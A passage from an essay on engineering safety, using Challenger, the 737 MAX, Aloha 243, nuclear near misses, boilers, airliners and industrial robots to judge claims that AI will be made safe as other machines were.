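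An official responsible for launch safety had estimated the risk of failure from the record of earlier rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought that one in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring the figure below one in 100. NASA officials objected that the Shuttle carried a crew, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The same question applies to the argument that robots will be safe because their makers will want them to be.

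NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is a loss rate of about one flight in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39 per cent if the engineers' estimate had been right.

The flight record can't settle finer disagreements. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

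- NASA management: one in 100,000
- engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne: one in 10,000
- engineers at NASA's Marshall center: one in 300
- an independent consultant: one or two in 100

No engine failure destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. By the 3/T rule, this shows only that the chance of such a loss was probably below one in 45 per flight, which is consistent with all four estimates.

### When accepted knowledge is wrong

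NASA's managers ignored evidence that they had, but engineers can also take all the available evidence seriously and still be wrong. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers come to trust dangerous machines, calls the result an "epistemic accident". Such an accident happens because a technical belief was false, even though people had good reasons to hold it. His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243.

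On 28 April 1988, the plane, a Boeing 737 with 95 people on board, was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of the cabin's roof and walls tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death. The passengers had their seat belts on, and the pilots managed to land on Maui.

As a safeguard against cracks, the Boeing 737 had metal strips called tear straps that divided its skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, opening a small flap that would let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing tested it by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin tore safely, as expected. The company also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the plane's intended life, and no major cracks appeared.

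But the test fuselage was new and dry, and its metal sheets were properly glued. The Aloha plane was 19 years old and had spent those years making short flights through warm, salty air. The glue between some of its sheets had failed, so salt water got in and corroded the metal, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed they grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. On this plane, a row of them suddenly joined into a crack longer than 40 inches, and the tear straps could not stop it.

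Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with Perrow's normal accidents, which come from strange combinations of small faults. Such a combination will probably never happen again, so engineers learn little from it. An epistemic accident comes from a false belief, such as one about how metal behaves. That belief affects every aircraft whose designers relied on it, so the accident is likely to recur until somebody finds the cause. In 1954, two de Havilland Comet airliners crashed within four months because metal fatigue had cracked their fuselages. Investigators could not find the cause of the first crash because the wreckage was in the sea. Downer also expects more epistemic accidents in novel machines, since their builders have less experience. That would put an unfamiliar kind of AI system at more risk than another aluminium airliner.

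The official investigators took a different view of the Aloha accident. *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the failed glue and the fatigue damage. *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988* quotes the investigators as saying that Aloha had "sufficient information" about problems with these joints to find and repair the damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, the board voted four to one, and it also blamed laxity at Boeing and at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation.

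If the investigators were right, better inspections would have prevented the accident, and Downer goes too far in calling it unavoidable. He admits that the accident can be interpreted differently, but argues that epistemic accidents must exist because all engineering knowledge is uncertain. He is right, but we can't infer from this how common they are. His account of the tear straps is more convincing. Boeing had tested them carefully and regulators had accepted the results, but both were wrong about how the straps would perform on an old aircraft.

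### Does a bad estimate mean a bad machine?

A defender of Asimov can accept all of this and still think that engineers will make robots safe, because a machine may be safe even if its engineers can't prove it. Littlewood and Strigini say that very reliable products exist, including some that run complex software. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. Nobody could have demonstrated before the switches went into use that they would meet this limit.

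Estimates and machines also improve as engineers study failures. The Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. After the Aloha accident, engineers revised their ideas about how cracks spread and how to inspect old aircraft. Downer wrote in 2010 that there had been no similar accident since.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the 3/T rule shows complex machines to be dangerous. The rule shows only how little a test can establish, and a poor estimate may be too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic. But the reply depends on people using the machine before they know how safe it is and learning from its failures. That is tolerable if each failure does limited damage, investigators can find the cause, and later machines are similar enough for the lesson to apply. The Aloha accident met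 all three conditions. An AI model that its makers replace every few months may not meet the last one, and if a single failure could be catastrophic, people would learn from it too late to prevent the harm.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be almost perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines drafted in 1991, analysts had to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed, so anyone who wanted a lower risk had to add separate protection. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure, which engineers can run for many systems.

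## Do organisations keep safeguards working under pressure?

Asimov expected robots to be as safe as people could make them. That takes good engineers, but someone also has to pay for each safeguard and keep it working through the years when nothing goes wrong and it seems only to cost money. NASA had good engineers when it launched the Space Shuttle Challenger, as did Boeing when it built the 737 MAX, and in both cases engineers had documented the fatal weakness before anyone died.

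### How damage to the Shuttle became acceptable

The Shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections. Two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the burning gas inside, with the second ring as a backup for the first. On 28 January 1986 both rings in one joint failed, hot gas burned through the booster's wall, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch.

By then NASA had been finding damaged O-rings for more than four years. After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers saw that hot gas had eroded a ring about a quarter of an inch thick to a depth of 0.053 inches. The design allowed for no erosion, but in tests a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so the engineers concluded that the joint could stand the damage. From 1984 many more flights came back with eroded rings. In January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, engineers found soot between two rings,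 which meant gas had got past the first. On a flight that April, gas burned right through a first ring and began to erode the second.

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent almost ten years working out why the launches continued. As Vaughan recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to draw on, as well as transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She found that the same five steps came round again and again:

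1. After a flight, engineers found unexpected damage and treated it as a sign of danger.
2. Managers officially acknowledged that the risk had grown.
3. Engineers analysed the damage.
4. Engineers and managers agreed that the risk was acceptable, and put this on record.
5. The Shuttle flew again.

If the shuttle came back safely, the decision to fly became a precedent. Engineers then compared the next damaged O-ring with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design, which allowed for none. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept warning signs as routine. The engineers also kept trying to fix the joint. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and each safe return made the fixes look successful.

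Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission, rejected NASA's argument that a ring eroded by a third of its radius still had a safety factor of three. He said that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The crack is evidence that the designers have misunderstood something, and they can't know how deep the next crack will be.

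Cost also affected which problems got attention. The manager of the booster project told Vaughan that he was spending far more time each day on the boosters' parachutes than on the eroding rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas the erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences".

Each NASA launch went through four levels of review, which should have caught the problem. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, without the contradictory data. Safety regulators from outside NASA came only occasionally and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the damage, but the people who might have stopped the launches heard about it only from people who had already decided it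 was acceptable.

### Did NASA's managers break the rules?

In the thirteenth month of her research on Challenger, Vaughan checked the three most controversial alleged violations of NASA's rules and found that all three decisions had followed the rules. She had picked Challenger as an example for a book about misconduct in organisations. The presidential commission's report gave the impression that managers under pressure to launch on time had knowingly taken a chance and broken the rules, and she had started out believing this.

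NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985, after the worst damage so far. A manager waived it before every later flight that year, which infuriated members of the commission, who took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review and approved an exception. Feynman had also been shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found them on the charts for other parts of the Shuttle too. NASA required engineers to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable, so the phrase showed that they had done the paperwork.

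In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the Shuttle's boosters, wrote that a joint failure would be a catastrophe. The word was less alarming inside NASA than it sounds to an outsider, because "catastrophe" was an official category there and more than 700 Shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. Until the night before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly himself agreed that the risk was acceptable.

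Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct. In her view, the schedule and the budget mattered, but they had become such a normal part of engineering at NASA that people no longer noticed when they gave up some safety to meet them.

That explanation weakens Asimov's argument more than the commission's does. If reckless managers caused the accident, NASA could replace them and punish anyone who did the same. It is much harder to prevent accidents caused by conscientious people who follow the rules and believe they are being careful.

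### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning was far below freezing. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Allan McDonald of Thiokol recalls hearing that the temperature might fall to 18°F (about −8°C) and worrying that the O-rings would not work properly. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so a ring might fill the gap too slowly when the booster ignited. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes that evening's teleconference between 34 people in three locations.

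Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the cold launch in January 1985. NASA's managers challenged the evidence that cold was to blame, since gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. One of them asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's people left the call for what was meant to be a five-minute discussion, which lasted about half an hour. During it, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended the launch.

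The data existed, although Columbia Magazine attributes the outcome to a lack of it. The presidential commission later counted every earlier flight and found that all four with joints at 63°F or colder had suffered O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was less than half a per cent. The engineers had a few hours to prepare, and they left out the undamaged flights, which were all warm and would have made the pattern obvious.

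Vaughan argues that the teleconference followed the same pattern as all the earlier decisions. NASA expected numbers, and Boisjoly's best evidence was how black the soot had been after the cold launch. She also points out that 15 working engineers took part and the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch, which made the evening look more like a fight between engineers and managers than it was.

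When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. His objection is fair for the evening before the launch. A contractor normally had to show that its part was ready to fly, but Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove that it was not. The managers chose to reverse the burden of proof, even if years of routine made that choice easy. Vaughan's account explains the earlier years much better than it explains that evening.

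NASA then redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and the new joints never caused another loss. But pieces of insulating foam had been breaking off the Shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft since the first flight, and NASA gradually came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the Shuttle disintegrated during re-entry.

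### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new version of its A320 that burned less fuel. Boeing did not think it had time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, which dated from 1967 and sat very low to the ground. To make them fit, Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this placement meant that engine thrust tended to push the nose higher when it was already high, which could make the wings lose lift. The control column also felt too slack in one of the manoeuvres required for certification.

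Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these did not work well enough, it added a software safeguard called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which caused two crashes. If the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

The 737 MAX has two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. This was less dangerous in the original design. Dominic Gates and Mike Baker of the Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the first version also had to detect unusually strong acceleration forces before it would act, and could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speeds, where those forces are weak, so Boeing dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit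 to 2.5 degrees. These changes made the safeguard much stronger and removed its independent check. The House Committee found that Boeing did not reanalyse what would happen if MCAS failed.

The managers who led the programme approved the stronger version in March 2016. Its chief engineer, Michael Teal, later told the committee's staff that he had not known three things when he approved it:

- MCAS relied on a single sensor.
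- It could activate repeatedly.
- A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when it activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four.

Other people at Boeing knew each of these facts. An engineer had asked about the single sensor in 2015. Another asked about repeated activation in 2016, after a test flight, and a colleague answered that he did not think it was a safety problem.

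On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a badly adjusted sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots pulled it back up, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that two switches would cut power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several faults afterwards but did not mention the switches, so the next crew never heard about the remedy. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

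### What Boeing told the pilots

The Lion Air pilots had probably never heard of MCAS. A few hours after the programme's leaders approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned about the redesign only after the first crash. Indonesian investigators noted that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, an older feature that also moves the stabiliser, but more slowly.

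Boeing's chief executive said later that the company had not wanted to burden pilots with details they did not need. The House Committee found a different reason in the minutes of a 2013 meeting. Boeing employees had worried that stressing that MCAS was new would mean closer checks by regulators and more pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

Training was expensive, so airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator time. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on one customer.

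Boeing let a second safeguard lapse. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software mistake disabled it on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

The committee's report was written by its Democratic staff and argues a case against Boeing. Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new, and the report concedes some of this. Some commentators blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots instead. Vaughan's warning about hindsight also applies, because anyone who searches 600,000 pages for bad decisions will find some. But hindsight can't explain the 2013 minutes, which record the reasons Boeing employees gave at the time.

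Boeing's case fits the normalisation of deviance less well than NASA's, because Boeing had no long series of safe flights from which to conclude that a single sensor was good enough. Structural secrecy fits much better, since Teal approved a system whose main dangers other people in his own programme knew about. But the plan to play down MCAS was closer to the calculated behaviour that Vaughan had expected to find at NASA and did not.

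### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study high reliability organisations, which seemed to disprove the pessimists. The researchers spent long periods with air traffic controllers and on the Navy's aircraft carriers, where jets land about a minute apart on a short, moving runway, next to fuel, bombs and parked aircraft. Many crew members are barely out of school, and much of the crew is replaced every year.

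Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described the practices used on aircraft carriers in a 1987 article, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. For each landing, the crew has to set the arresting wires for the weight of the incoming aircraft, and several people call out and confirm the setting. Officers who are not in charge of the landing also listen in and speak up if something sounds wrong. The crew trains constantly, partly because so many of its members are new. Anyone on deck, however junior, can stop flight operations immediately without asking permission, and nobody punishes a sailor for being wrong.

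An incident on the carrier Carl Vinson shows the last practice in use. A seaman reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent all the aircraft in the air to bases on land until somebody found the tool. The next day, the officers commended the seaman at a ceremony.

La Porte and Paula Consolini observed that air traffic control organises itself differently when it gets busy. On a quiet day, controllers follow standard procedures and supervisors oversee them. When traffic builds up in one sector, colleagues gather behind the controller handling it and watch for conflicts he might miss. During those minutes, knowledge of the sector matters more than rank. Perrow had argued that no organisation could both centralise its decisions and leave them to the people on the spot. These organisations seem to do both by switching between the two.

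The researchers in these studies picked organisations that were already safe and described what they did. If unsafe organisations also hold drills and double-check settings, those practices may not explain the difference in safety. Carriers have also had serious accidents, such as the 1967 fire on the Forrestal that killed 134 men. And the researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain can stop flying in bad conditions.

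### Sagan's test: nuclear weapons

Sagan tried to find out which school was right. He chose American nuclear weapons because their safety record seemed to favour the optimists. The publisher of his 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, writes that the record "appears to be extraordinarily good". In the book, Sagan checks that record against formerly classified archives.

One incident that Sagan found happened during the Cuban missile crisis. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for fighters to take off. The pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons. They had been told there would be no practice alerts during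 the crisis, so they assumed that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights and stopped them.

His other main case involves a safeguard that could have started a war. American commanders feared that a Soviet attack would begin by destroying the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. They kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead so that, if the base went silent, the crew could see whether it had been bombed or had merely lost its connection. On 21 January 1968, cushions that a crew member had stowed near a heating vent caught fire, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

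Sagan asks what would have happened if the bomber had hit the base or one of its bombs had gone off. The radar and the aircraft meant to check on it would have been lost together, which would have looked to commanders in the United States exactly like the attack they were expecting. The flights were a backup for the radar, but a single accident on the bomber could have disabled both. By Sagan's account, the people who planned the flights had not foreseen this.

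Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the archival evidence better than its rival. His conference abstract *Limits of safety* gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly, and people's "parochial interests" hinder learning from accidents. An officer may not report a near miss because doing so could damage his unit's reputation or his own career, and other units then don't hear about it. This is roughly the opposite of what happened on the Carl Vinson.

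Organisations also face pressure to weaken the safeguards themselves. A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use, and a lock that helps prevent accidental detonation can get in the way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force for years kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

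Defenders of the optimistic view reply that there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion. The wrong signal did reach the pilots at Volk Field, but an officer stopped them. The bombs at Thule burned and broke apart without a nuclear explosion, as their designers intended. La Porte also complained in a 1994 reply, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement. He wrote that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations avoid accidents, and had never said that good organisation could rule them out.

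By the 3/T rule, 81 years without an accidental nuclear explosion show only that the worldwide rate is probably below one in 27 years. The record therefore does not rule out one accidental explosion every 30 years, which nobody would call safe. Sagan's near misses matter because they are the only other evidence about how often the last safeguard has to work. They do not give a rate either, but they suggest that the margin was thinner than the officials in charge believed. Sagan is wrong only if one reads him as saying that the safeguards did no good.

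### When safeguards last

Safeguards last longest where people quickly find out that one has stopped working. A carrier crew handles dozens of landings a day and notices a wrongly set wire at once. The Shuttle flew only nine times in its busiest year, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that eroded O-rings did not matter. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before MCAS caused a fatal crash. Managers find safeguards against rare disasters easiest to neglect, because they get almost no feedback on them until a disaster happens.

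Outside inspectors can make up for some of this if they have their own information and the power to act on it. The FAA had too little of both. It relied on Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, and in a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". The House Committee also describes a dispute over whether an exploding engine could cut the cable to the 737 MAX's rudder. At least 18 FAA officials thought the design broke the safety rules, but FAA management approved it. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that there might be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After a second 737 MAX crashed, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Having several independent regulators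 is a form of redundancy, but here it worked only after two crashes.

Liability should push companies in the same direction. The grounding after the crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, at least 50 times what it would have owed Southwest for the simulator training. A company that weighed the two sums correctly would have paid for the training, but the discount was certain under the contract, and few people at Boeing took the possibility of crashes seriously. The people who make such decisions also rarely bear the financial loss themselves. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Liability has even less effect on a body such as an air force, which has no customers to lose.

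Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the work without suffering much for it. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the Boeing factory that built the 737 MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off" about exhausted workers and poor quality control. When they met, Pierson said that the military would halt production over problems like these. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Investigators have not blamed either problem for the 737 MAX crashes.

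Commercial pressure makes it harder to stop work for safety. An aircraft carrier captain who sends his aircraft away to look for a lost tool loses an afternoon's training, while an aircraft factory that stops production loses money and may lose customers to Airbus. Companies do sometimes stop, as some AI developers did when they paused training in 2026, but usually after something has gone wrong. Yet every airline captain has the right to refuse to take off, and airlines have learned to accept the delays.

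## Which dangerous machines has engineering made safe, and does AI resemble them?

Asimov's pressure cooker is a small boiler, and boilers are some of the best evidence he could have chosen. By the end of the nineteenth century, they were exploding almost daily in the United States. Thomson (2013) points out in *Learning from Ignorance* that a "boiler explosion" in the news today is nearly always a gas leak that has caught fire, because the older kind has become so rare. Airliners and industrial robots also have good safety records. These examples are hand-picked, so they show what success required but not how often engineers achieve it.

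### Steam boilers

On 27 April 1865, boilers on the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,500 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. The boat could legally carry 376 passengers and had more than 2,000 on board. Its captain, who owned a share in it, earned $5 for each soldier and $10 for each officer. A few days earlier, mechanics had cut a bulging section out of a boiler and riveted a thinner plate over the hole. The official inquiry blamed this repair and low water in the boilers, although *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says that nobody ever determined the cause.

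In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to insurance records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). ASME, founded in 1880, counts 159 explosions that year and more than 2,000 in its first decade. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890 and fewer before that, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year.

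These boilers generally had safety valves, a safeguard on Asimov's list. But operators raised the pressure above the limit when they wanted more power, and the people who designed and repaired boilers did not understand why the metal failed. Rivet holes concentrated the stress, impurities in the water caused corrosion, and repeated pressure changes slowly weakened the shell.

The first real improvement came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, which insured a boiler only after inspecting it and reinspected it regularly. Even so, explosions became more frequent for decades. In March 1905 a boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof, and 58 people died. The factory used the old boiler as a backup during maintenance on a newer one, and it had passed an inspection three months earlier.

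After another explosion at a shoe factory the following year, Massachusetts adopted the strictest boiler rules in the country. ASME published a national code in 1915, with limits on pressure, minimum distances between rows of rivets and minimum capacities for relief valves. Some manufacturers hated it, and John C. Parker, an engineer in the boiler business in Philadelphia, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. But ASME says that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have made at least parts of the code law.

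By about 1970 the rate of boiler explosions in the United States had fallen almost to zero, even though steam pressures in power stations had risen from about 10 atmospheres to 160. ACHR News' *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002) reports 12 deaths in 2001, including those from accidents with other pressure vessels. The population was nearly six times as large as in 1880, so the risk to the average person had fallen more than a hundredfold since then.

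The code was not the only reason boilers became safer. Thomson also mentions better steel, reliable welding, new methods of finding hidden cracks and a science of how metal breaks. Boilers still failed, however. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997), published by an association of boiler inspectors, counts 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996. The usual causes were low water, operator error and poor maintenance, much as in 1865, but only about one incident in 27 injured anybody. Engineers had learned to build boilers whose failures were mostly harmless, a better result than Asimov promised.

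### Airliners

Air travel has an equally impressive record. In *Airline Safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra estimated the chance that a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world would be killed on it.

| Period | Chance of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
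| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of almost 40 in about half a century. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million airline flights in 2024. The number of deaths varies a lot from year to year. One Air India crash in June 2025 killed 260 people, more than died on board in all seven accidents of 2024.

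Much of the improvement came in response to crashes. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington in bad weather flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. American regulators then required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In August 1985 a violent downdraught near the runway at Dallas brought down a Delta jet and killed more than 130 people. Regulators later required warning equipment and pilot training for such winds. Thousands of aircraft were similar enough to benefit from each lesson.

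### Industrial robots

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, was the first person known to have died in a robot accident. On 25 January 1979, he was fetching parts from a storage rack when the arm of a robot that did the same job struck him. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*).

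The usual safeguards don't require a robot to have any information about people. A fence surrounds the robot, and an interlock cuts the power to its arm when someone opens the gate. Where workers have to pass parts in and out, a row of light beams can replace a section of the fence, and the robot stops if anything breaks a beam. Engineers calculate how far the beams must be from the robot. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to stop, the distance must be at least 0.8 metres, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm.

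Sometimes a technician has to stand inside the fence while the robot is powered, for instance to teach it a new movement. The robot may then move at no more than 25 centimetres per second, and only while the technician holds down a switch. Before repairing the robot, the technician should turn off the power and padlock the power switch.

Layne, of the American government's institute for occupational safety, found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017. Each period of about five years had seven to nine deaths, while the number of robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. He thinks he missed some deaths, because he had to search accident records for words such as "robot". Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier count of 61 from the same institute, for a slightly shorter period. Even that is fewer than three a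 year, out of about 5,000 annual workplace deaths in the country.

At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance, when workers have a reason to go past the fence. One worker was standing on a robot, looking for tools, when the machine started its next cycle. In every case Layne describes in detail, nobody had properly shut off the power and locked it out.

The record of industrial robots supports Asimov's example of the banister much better than it supports his First Law, because a fence protects people even if the robot can't detect them.

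Some newer robots work beside people without a fence, so more of the protection has to be in the machine. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, changed in 2025 partly for this reason. It now includes earlier guidance on shared workspaces, which lets a robot either slow down and stop as someone approaches or move gently enough that a collision stays within set limits of force and pressure. It also specifies more explicitly how reliable each safety function must be, and it covers cybersecurity, because an intruder who can change a robot's speed limit can remove that safeguard. The standard uses "collaborative" to describe how a robot is used rather than the robot itself, because an arm that moves gently can still injure someone if it is holding a knife.

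### What the successes have in common

Boilers, airliners and industrial robots differ a great deal, but their histories share five features:

1. They failed often, and each failure did limited harm. Even the Sultana disaster left the rest of the country's boilers intact.
2. Their designs changed slowly, so a lesson from one machine applied to the next. (Boeing's trouble with the 737 MAX began when it added something new to an old aircraft.)
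3. Engineers understood the physics, or came to understand it, and could calculate how much stress a plate could bear or how quickly an arm would stop.
4. People outside the manufacturer examined the failures.
5. Somebody could make everyone apply the lessons, whether a regulator, a court or an insurer.

### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe in much the same way. In a 2023 interview with TIME (*Yann LeCun*), he ridiculed the idea that a slightly faulty superintelligent system would take over the world as soon as somebody switched it on. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people on board without testing it. He said anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but making one reliable takes real expertise and took decades. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of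 passengers.

LeCun also had a specific safeguard in mind. Engineers would hard-wire certain objectives into an AI system so that it "by construction, cannot produce an output" that breaks them. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes a type of machine that could work like this, although it doesn't discuss guardrails. The machine has a model of the world that predicts the effects of its actions. When someone gives it a goal, it searches for a series of actions that the model predicts will achieve it. Guardrails would be extra conditions on the search, so the machine would reject any plan that it predicted would break one. Mathematically, it would minimise a quantity, such as the distance from the goal, with the guardrails as constraints.

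This is very close to Asimov's idea of a brain in which harming someone is not an available choice. It has an advantage over a rule that a model has learned to follow, because the machine would check every plan against the constraint before acting. But the machine can only check the outcomes it predicts. The robot that poisoned the glass in *The Naked Sun* would have passed the check, since it did not expect anyone to drink. A powerful search may also find plans that satisfy the wording of a guardrail but defeat its purpose. LeCun thinks writing guardrails is less difficult than people claim because it resembles writing laws for people. But human laws depend on judges to interpret them and on citizens who mostly share the lawmakers' idea of what counts as harm.

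Another difficulty is that nobody has built the machine LeCun describes. He told TIME that there was no good design yet for a superintelligent system. In 2026 he still thought that several conceptual breakthroughs were needed, and he called the problem "a scientific question" rather than one of engineering resources. He was nevertheless confident that people would remain in charge of machines more intelligent than themselves, saying, "we will still be their boss." Engineers made turbojets safe by refining an existing engine, which they cannot yet do with the machines in LeCun's prediction. Companies do sell language models, but by his own account these do not plan as those machines would.

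LeCun's best evidence is a more modest example, automatic emergency braking, which uses neural networks to recognise obstacles and which he says has reduced frontal collisions by 40 per cent. The study he cites, from 2015, is about rear-end crashes and low-speed braking systems, so it can't support the claim as he states it. But emergency braking is a good example of AI that engineers can make safe by ordinary means, because it does one thing and they can count the crashes with and without it.

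### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI as a whole to change society over decades, as electricity did, because a new method must first become a useful product and people must then reorganise their work around it. Concern for safety slows this further where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what people will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

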